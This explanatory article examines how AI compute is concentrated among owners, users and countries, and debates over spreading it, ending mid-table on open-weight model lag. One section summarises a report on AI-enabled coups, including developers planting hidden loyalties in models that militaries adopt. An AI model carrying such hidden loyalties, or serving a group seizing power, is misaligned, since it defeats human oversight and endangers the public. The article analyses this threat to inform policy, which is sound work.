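# Widely distributed compute as a check on concentrated AI power

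## What is AI compute, and who holds it?

In artificial intelligence (AI), compute means the specialised chips that developers use to build and run models, and the processing those chips deliver. A few companies own most of it. Advocates of open-source software and critics of the technology industry argue that spreading compute among many more owners would stop a handful of firms or governments from dominating AI. Others reply that a few compute-rich actors are easier for regulators to oversee and can more easily agree to slow down. Both sides assume that compute is concentrated, and it is, but the degree depends on whether one counts owners or users, companies or countries.

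### What the chips do

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Building or running a model means multiplying and adding such numbers many trillions of times, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these calculations at once. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, and the five companies together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

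Developers need chips for research, training and running finished models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts all three. In research, engineers train small trial models and compare methods. In training, they feed a model vast amounts of data and adjust its weights until its outputs improve. Running a finished model, which the industry calls inference, happens whenever someone puts a question to a chatbot or sets an AI agent to work. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half its compute for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An organisation with just enough chips for one big training run would therefore still lack most of the compute a leading developer uses.

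Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures a mix of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. For each type of chip, it divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance varies with the task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that chips can improve at inference by much more than their raw speed suggests.

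### The supply chain

Chips reach a model developer through a long chain of companies. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and manufacturers called foundries make them with materials and machinery from specialised suppliers. Other firms assemble the chips into racks of servers. Data-centre operators install the racks and connect them to power and networks, and cloud providers sell developers time on the machines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, finds that each stage often has only a few suppliers and that firms increasingly operate at several stages. Google, perhaps the fullest example, designs its own chips (TPUs), owns data centres, rents out capacity and includes Google DeepMind, a frontier developer (an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability).

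Between chip design and model development, the supply chain is most concentrated at the foundry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while Nvidia, the dominant designer, accounts for just over 60% of compute. Taiwan also packages nearly all advanced AI chips, turning finished silicon into usable components, according to 何's (2026) report for a Taiwanese news service, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Chipmaking also depends on China, which has about 90% of the rare earths it requires, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Distributing finished chips more widely would leave all of these dependencies in place.

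### Owning, using and having access

An owner of compute decides who may run what on the chips, and can sell or repurpose them. A user has capacity set aside for its own purposes, either rented or allotted by a parent company. Access requires only an account and a budget. It lets people buy time on a cloud or send requests to a model that another company runs, but gives them no say over the machines.

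The company that uses an AI chip is often not the one that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out. Google DeepMind's parent company owns more compute than any other company, but rents much of it to outsiders or uses it for other products. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor, one entire data centre of about 300,000 H100e and part of another.

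It is sometimes unclear which company's use a chip should count toward. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) excludes these chips from OpenAI's total, though including them could raise it by up to about 25%. It includes the comparable capacity for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it. Figures for "use" therefore already depend on a judgement about control, even without considering how far a company that rents chips can act against the owner's wishes.

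### Who owns it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five companies are known as hyperscalers, which are very large owners of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most, with around 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. Meta owned about a tenth of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had fallen over time.

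Companies do not publish inventories of their chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mostly from reported revenue, and then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to its largest cloud customers, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to help split that half among named companies. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's own chips to Google and all of Amazon's to Amazon, which helps explain why the hyperscalers' share of all compute is well above their share of Nvidia's sales.

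The method has gaps because designers book sales weeks or months before the chips are running, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners. The rise from 63% to 71% may not continue. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue slipped, and Nvidia said its other customers accounted for most of the growth.

### Many owners, many countries, many sites

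People call compute "distributed" when it has many owners or when it is spread across many countries or sites. The sense most directly relevant to concentrated power is control by many independent owners, wherever the machines are. If a company has fifty data centres on four continents, its compute is geographically distributed, but one owner still controls all of it.

Compute is more concentrated by country than by owner. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. No single company has a share close to the American one, and the five hyperscalers together only about match it. According to 何, the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. 何 also reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.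 China's 10% share of compute and the 5% in the ownership data measure different things. Epoch AI derived the 10% from trade records, which track where chips arrive, whereas the ownership estimate is based on the buyer's nationality and stops at the end of 2025.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about the Chinese figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's ownership estimate omits smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the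 Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. The ratio varies with the method, but it is large in all of these estimates.

AI compute is less concentrated by site than by owner. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, used Epoch AI's data to report that more than 60 giant AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. Three of the 60 largest were in China. Together, the giant data centres had about 12 million H100e, roughly 27% of the compute then deployed, so most of the world's compute must be in smaller data centres or in ones that Epoch AI has not mapped. Since the hyperscalers own some 71% of the total, they must also own much of the compute at those other sites.

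### Who uses it

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five American frontier developers were using in December 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from its median estimates.

| Developer | Median use (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
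| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo from its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain the difference.

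Google DeepMind's figure involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the 5 million H100e Google owned were running, and that DeepMind had 46% of those, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. By the same kind of reasoning, Meta's lab had about half of Meta's running chips, and the rest went mainly to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Either OpenAI or DeepMind may have had the most compute at the end of 2025.

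The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market, so it gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. The index for the five developers is about 2,200, based on the median estimates of their use. Five equal firms would score 2,000, so the result reflects the small number of firms included much more than any one firm's dominance. The uncertainty in the estimates hardly changes the index, which is still only about 2,450 with DeepMind at the top of its interval and the others at their medians.

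The figure is based on each developer's share of the five developers' combined total, so it excludes the rest of the world market, including every Chinese developer. Measured against the roughly 16 million H100e that were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, the same five fleets would contribute only about 325 points. The rest of the index would depend on how other users divide the remaining compute, and no full breakdown of that exists. The data on ownership allow a firmer estimate. If Google owned 25% of the world total and the other four hyperscalers shared 46%, those five owners alone would contribute at least 1,150 points, however the 46% is split. Compute is therefore probably more concentrated among owners than among users.

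### Where use is heading

The five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute going into 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That calculation uses a world total of 16 million H100e, which assumes chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million and the median estimates for the five developers add up to about half of it, although Google and Meta would then have fewer chips in use too. Epoch AI does not fully account for the remaining compute. Likely users include second-tier developers, companies that run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), recommender systems, and work in biology, robotics, and image and sound generation.

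Epoch AI expects leading developers to slow their growth in compute, or to dominate the industry, or both. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that they could grow no faster than the chip industry, and to keep quadrupling, they would need spending on chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

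Epoch AI's Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding compute.

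Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to a Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects the two companies to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, on chips three to five times as powerful per watt as the previous generation. His prediction is higher than Epoch AI's illustration, in which the two would have about 40% by the middle of 2028, and it depends on the industry adding 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 70 in 2028. In either case, the two companies would be using much of the world's AI compute. They still rent nearly all of theirs, though both have reportedly considered investing in their own, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026.

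## Why might spreading compute keep AI power in check?

Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and two developers may soon use most of it. The argument for distributing it more widely has five premises:

1. Control of compute gives an organisation power over AI, and through AI over much else.
2. Few organisations have that control.
3. Those few can abuse their power or use it to entrench themselves.
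4. A larger number of independent holders would restrain them.
5. The dangers that come with more holders are smaller than the gain.

The first four premises are empirical claims with uneven evidence. The first held while developers improved models mainly by adding chips, but methods that need less compute could weaken it. Ownership data support the second well. The evidence for the third includes a record of commercial pressure, but the worst political abuses are still forecasts. The fourth is the least tested, because nobody has yet spread compute on the scale that leading developers use. The fifth combines estimates of risk with a value judgement about how much safety people should give up for freedom. Much of the opposition is to this premise, because more holders of compute means more organisations to oversee and to persuade to slow down.

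### How a few holders could abuse their power

Most AI developers can't afford all the compute they need, so the companies that own it can set terms. *Computational Power and AI* (2023), a report by Vipra and Myers West for the AI Now Institute, found that cloud companies sold compute to AI labs at steep discounts to gain market share, often as part of a deal for a stake in the lab. The report says OpenAI accepted outside investment and DeepMind sold itself mainly because of the cost of compute. These ties can outlast a lab's dependence on one supplier. By 2025, OpenAI could buy compute from other companies, but Microsoft still had a right to 20% of its revenue and access to its intellectual property, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025).

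Size also gives a company leverage over governments, because a company whose failure would hurt millions of people can ask for help that a small one would never get. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had signed more than $1 trillion of deals with chipmakers and cloud companies, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, the losses would spread to those partners and then to the pension funds and households invested in them. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief called for a government guarantee for AI investment. Chief executive Sam Altman distanced himself from the idea after a public backlash, but Myers West argues that federal loans and land for data centres already amount to a bailout.

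Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes or holds power illegally has so far needed the cooperation of many people who could refuse: soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a refusal by those people would no longer stop a coup.

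Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey only that person. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that other institutions, such as the army, later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer networks.

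Compute limits how much AI labour a group can use at once. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If we arbitrarily assume that one H100e can run one AI worker around the clock, that fleet would supply as many hours of labour as about 7 million people working 40 hours a week. The true number depends on the model and the task. A coup would also require physical force, which chips alone do not provide.

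Spreading compute would mainly help against exclusive access, because other groups could then run comparable systems. It would help less against hidden loyalties. More organisations could search military software for them, but if the search failed, the compromised weapons would still obey the plotters, no matter how many data centres other people owned. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also recommend measures that don't necessarily require new owners of compute: audits, rules against AI systems assisting coups, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies.

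### How more holders could restrain them

The most familiar restraint is competition. A developer that raises prices or quietly worsens its service will lose customers if a rival offers something nearly as good and switching is easy. But switching is often hard. Vipra and Myers West point out that programmers know Nvidia's CUDA software well and have few alternatives, which ties them to Nvidia's chips. Two competing AI services may also run on the same company's machines, leaving customers with a choice of models but little choice about who owns the compute. Chatham House, a British policy institute, noted in a 2024 essay that customers who pay one of several AI providers are indirectly paying an even smaller set of cloud companies.

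Outside researchers also act as a check when they reproduce a company's results or find faults in them. In 2022, more than 1,000 researchers released BLOOM, an open language model they had trained on a French public supercomputer. It was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then about two years old. Reproducing a leading model would be much harder now that training one costs billions of dollars. Testing a finished model takes far less compute, but if the model is closed, outsiders need the developer's permission no matter how much compute they have. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that independent experts could not evaluate the company's claims.

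More suppliers would also give customers and governments more bargaining power. Nvidia tried to create such suppliers in 2023 because it worried about the power of its main customers, the largest cloud companies. It gave smaller providers preferential access to its H100 chips and invested $100 million in one of them, CoreWeave. Microsoft, short of chips itself, agreed to rent from CoreWeave in a deal potentially worth billions of dollars. By 2025, however, CoreWeave had heavy debts and depended almost entirely on Microsoft and other big technology companies, according to the AI Now Institute, so it was in a poor position to stand up to them.

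A government that has several compute suppliers, or compute of its own, has less to lose from regulating a large company. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* (2025) gives the example of Microsoft announcing a huge investment in British compute soon after the UK's competition authority opened an investigation into the cloud market. AI Now reads the investment as a way to discourage the regulator from acting. Microsoft may also have had ordinary business reasons, but a country that badly needs the investment will find it harder to regulate the company and risk losing it.

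If competition, criticism and bargaining all fail, rivals with compute can still defend themselves. A hospital or bank could use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software before an attacker exploits them. A government could use it to detect a propaganda campaign or plan a response to another state's weapons. This only works if defence does not take much more resources than attack. AI might help design a vaccine against an engineered virus, for example, but people would still need factories to produce it and time to distribute it.

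These restraints require different amounts of compute. Thousands of modest university clusters would improve scrutiny but would not give customers another leading model to switch to. Two or three equally strong companies would give customers that choice, though they might all treat outside researchers badly. Defence requires the most compute, because a defender may need systems nearly as capable as the attacker's.

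### The open-source case

Open-source advocates who wanted to spread AI power first focused mainly on access to models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, opposed proposals to license AI developers. Someone with a full model can do much more with it than a customer with restricted access, so Howard expected licensing to give a few organisations an enormous advantage and to attract people who want power. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open, partly because he thought people with good intentions would outnumber those with bad ones.

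A few months later, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put more weight on defence. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority, such as secure software and better protection against infectious disease. He reported nine polls of his Twitter followers and others. In every poll, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. Yet he doubted that a balance among many AI developers would be stable. Ethereum's users had to work constantly to stop a few participants from dominating the network, and he expected this to be harder with very powerful AI.

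The Chatham House essay from 2024 called for governments to treat decentralising AI power as a goal in itself, like antitrust policy. It acknowledged that most organisations could not afford to create new models but could more easily adapt existing ones. Open-weight models therefore let many people run and modify AI, but leave them dependent on whichever wealthy company chooses to release the next one. The essay proposed public supercomputers as part of the solution.

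In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives compute a more central role in the argument. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but objects to a "permissioned frontier", in which a few companies decide who may work with the best systems. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but can barely use the systems companies have built on them. Konwinski compares safety research to medicine and aviation, which improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

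Konwinski's main example is a policy that let Anthropic degrade some of its product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected that the company was doing this without telling users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem is that the company assumed the decision was its to make. The episode supports the third premise, since a company used its control of a leading model against possible competitors. It is weaker evidence for the fourth because, by Konwinski's own account, Anthropic backed down after public criticism, without any redistribution of compute. Users with their own chips and an open-weight model would have avoided the policy, but they would have had to use a worse model.

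Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution that would give researchers from many organisations frontier-scale compute, leading models and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. He reports that academic and industry researchers at the Open Frontier meeting resolved to build one, but he does not say how much compute it would need or who would decide which projects get it. If a single body ran the commons, it would add only one independent holder of compute, though it might have thousands of users.

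He also concedes the commons could not match the budgets of the largest private developers. He hopes a smaller budget will push its researchers towards new model designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. Those researchers would then be useful critics of the companies and perhaps a source of alternatives. But the commons might not give ordinary users a rival to switch to, and it would be a weak defence against a developer that abused its lead.

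Konwinski bases his optimism on the internet, whose designers chose open protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can copy a protocol at almost no cost, but two researchers cannot both use the same chip at full capacity, so someone has to pay for each additional machine. Open protocols also failed to prevent concentration among the businesses built on them. Konwinski counts cloud computing among the internet's successes, and the largest cloud companies now own much of the compute whose concentration worries him.

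Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, uses the personal computer as a precedent. In the 1970s, hobbyists in California wanted to replace the mainframes of companies such as IBM with small, cheap machines, and their movement led to the Apple II. AI has so far gone the other way, with larger models in larger data centres. The essay agrees that more computation produces more intelligence but argues that people can still choose how to divide the resulting power. It concludes that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. This argument supports checks and balances but leaves open whether they should come from more owners of compute or from laws that bind the current owners.

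### AI Now's case

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, agrees that a few companies have too much power over AI. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West argued that control of compute affects who can build AI, who profits and what kind of AI people build. They based the last point on the researcher Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea may succeed because it suits the available machines rather than because it is the best. Cloud companies that have bought huge numbers of AI chips have a strong reason to encourage methods that need those chips, even if smaller models would serve the public better.

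Vipra and Myers West recommended antitrust measures, including structural separation between cloud computing and AI development. They also wanted rules requiring compute providers to treat all customers equally and making it easier to switch between different companies' hardware. Equal treatment would widen access to compute without changing who owns it. Separation might not make ownership any less concentrated, because if Amazon had to sell its cloud business, the new company could own just as many chips as Amazon did.

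The two researchers were wary of using public money to spread compute. They feared, for example, that dominant manufacturers could capture American chip subsidies even if new factories opened in more places. AI Now Institute and Data & Society's *Democratize AI?* (2021) had already criticised the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to provide researchers with shared compute and data. The AI Now Institute argued that, in the short to medium term, the government would have to license the infrastructure from the same large technology companies whose power it hoped to reduce. Public spending would then increase those companies' income and make them harder to regulate.

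By 2025, the AI Now Institute had hardened its position. In *Artificial Power*, it argued that people cannot fight the power of technology companies without rejecting the industry's pursuit of large-scale AI. It also denied that cheaper models would solve the problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model in January 2025 that had used relatively little compute in its final training run, some observers expected the big cloud companies to lose their advantage. AI Now replied that these companies benefit either way. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it becomes cheap, they can sell more AI through their existing software, advertising and cloud businesses. This is a good explanation of why they might remain profitable, but they could do so and still lose some control, because a university that can run a good model on its own chips needs less permission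 from them.

*Artificial Power* also said that AI had no profitable uses, even in the foreseeable future. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Myers West acknowledged that revenues were growing quickly but questioned whether they could ever cover the industry's costs. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $131 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. She asked Congress to investigate how companies finance this expansion, relieve the burden on household budgets and stop the bailout, but she did not ask it to provide anyone else with compute.

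AI Now's work on data centres is more explicit. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) sets out ways for state and local governments to stop or restrict new data centres, and offers weaker protections for places where a ban is not feasible. The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (November 2026) opposes a bill that it says would speed up data-centre construction and override local authorities, and welcomes the election of candidates who favoured moratoria. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Introducing “The Data Centers Are Coming”* (2026) makes a similar argument, describing the construction boom as an attempt by four companies to extend their monopoly power.

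AI Now therefore wants governments to regulate and split up the existing owners of compute and restrain the growth of their data centres, rather than give many more organisations large numbers of chips. It supports public investment in technology, but wants that investment to go towards innovation "without AI at the center". Its researchers took the same view of Europe in June 2026, arguing that boosting supply and demand there could not on its own free the AI market from dominant American companies.

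### Where the two camps part

Konwinski and AI Now can agree on the first three premises and on much of the evidence for them. They disagree about whether leading AI is worth having. Konwinski compares it to electricity and the railways, and wants more people to reach the frontier. AI Now considers large-scale AI harmful in its present form and wants society to put its effort elsewhere. Konwinski also treats catastrophic misuse as a serious risk that more researchers should study, while AI Now complains that debates about existential risk distract from the harm AI does to people's wages, bills and rights.

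The disagreement has practical consequences for a research commons, which would need new data centres or space in existing ones. Local moratoria like those AI Now supports could block new data centres. Existing space would probably come from the large cloud companies, an arrangement AI Now has objected to since 2021.

Each programme could also leave concentration worse if governments adopted it alone. A moratorium on data centres would limit the growth of the largest owners but also protect them from newcomers, who would have nowhere to put their chips. Governments would need AI Now's proposed rules on equal treatment and separation to offset that advantage. A commons without any restraint on the largest owners would risk losing share as they grew. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, a commons that started with 1% of it and never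 expanded would have about 0.3% after one year and 0.1% after two.

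## Does control of compute still decide who has AI power?

A research commons with a shrinking share of the world's chips could still train better models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. If methods improved fast enough and everyone could use them, owning fewer chips might no longer matter much. But so far, the largest chip owners seem to have gained at least as much from better methods as anyone else.

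### More capability from the same chips

Effective compute is a developer's physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability it gets from each unit of compute. Suppose one developer has 100,000 H100e and another has 10,000, and that training a model to do a junior accountant's work takes 20,000 H100e for three months. Only the larger developer can train it in that time. If someone then publishes a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency, the same training takes 10,000 H100e, and the smaller developer can do it too. But the larger developer can now do what would have taken 200,000 H100e before, and it still has ten times as much effective compute as the smaller one.

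*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better training methods. More developers can reach a given level of capability, which the paper calls the access effect, and each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget, which it calls the performance effect. Cheaper hardware has the same two effects, and the combined savings can be large. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

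In the paper's main example, a large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has moved on to something better. The example assumes that all three keep their spending constant and learn about every improvement at the same time. Both assumptions favor the smaller developers, because the largest companies have increased their spending fastest and publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

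A leader in compute can lose its advantage when a task has a ceiling on performance. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly helps. But in a lawsuit or financial trading, the side with the slightly better system may win most of the money.

### Who gains from better methods

By one widely used estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured the compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor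 of ten. Even after adding published estimates for other improvements, they could explain less than a factor of 100.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, two changes that help developers more when they have more compute. In very small training runs, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware.

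This is a long extrapolation, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion. They also left out everything after 2023, including recent advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises another possible explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With fewer chips, they might have looked harder for methods that help small developers.

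Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning came from training compute, from methods shared across the industry, and from its developer's own techniques. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute used for the top model in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold. Methods mattered much more for models trained with less compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold.

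### Could small developers still catch up?

More compute brings diminishing returns, so a small developer might eventually come close to a large one even if it never matches its spending. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made this argument using loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). In their model, two developers start with $1,000 each. One spends the same amount every year, while the other increases its spending about 3.6-fold annually. Every year, both get 1.4 times as much computation for a dollar and methods that are 2.8 times as efficient. With these values, the difference between their losses after *t* years is roughly:

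0.85 × (0.81ᵗ − 0.66ᵗ)

The first term inside the brackets is the small developer's avoidable error, and the second is the large developer's. The difference starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, and falls to 0.09 by year ten, when the large developer is spending about 340,000 times as much as the small one.

The weak point of the *Meek Models* argument is its assumption that both developers benefit equally from better methods. The later experiments with small models suggest that they don't. If the small developer's methods improved only 1.4-fold a year and the large developer's still improved 2.8-fold, the difference after ten years would be about 0.29. It would still shrink eventually, but the small developer would be much further behind for a long time. The argument is also about learning from a fixed body of human text. *Meek Models* leaves open whether it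 would hold for models that learn from their own attempts or compete directly with each other.

A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal, depending on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) proves that if performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on an exam, the gap between the two kinds of developer eventually disappears. If performance has no limit, the leader keeps an advantage unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

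Both kinds of measure can describe the same model. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%. Few users would notice the difference on a single step. But if one mistake ruins the whole job, the first model has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance of finishing a job of about 693.

People who want power over others usually need to outdo their rivals, so even a narrow lead may be valuable. A chess program on a cheap smartphone can beat any human, but it may still lose to a program on a bigger computer. Many dangers, by contrast, depend on a fixed level of capability. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it remains dangerous even when better models exist. Cheaper capability could therefore spread some of the dangers of advanced AI long before it takes away the leaders' power.

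### Chinese developers as a test

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, so the progress of Chinese developers is some evidence of how much compute matters. DeepSeek was the first whose progress raised serious doubts about the restrictions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares models from different years on the same tests. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 followed a month later and, like OpenAI's o1, worked through problems at length before answering. An improved R1 closed the remaining gap with OpenAI's first such model in May 2025, about eight and a half months after that model's release. According to the paper, though, nobody used the original R1 for economically valuable work.

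By late 2026, Chinese models were good enough for much of the programming and office work that companies paid American AI developers for. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 on its index of general capability. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at launch, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Kimi was also half the price of Opus 5.5. In mid-November, Alibaba launched another strong model, Qwen4-Max, and claimed that it rivalled the leading American models, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba kept the weights private.

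Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when weights became public |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
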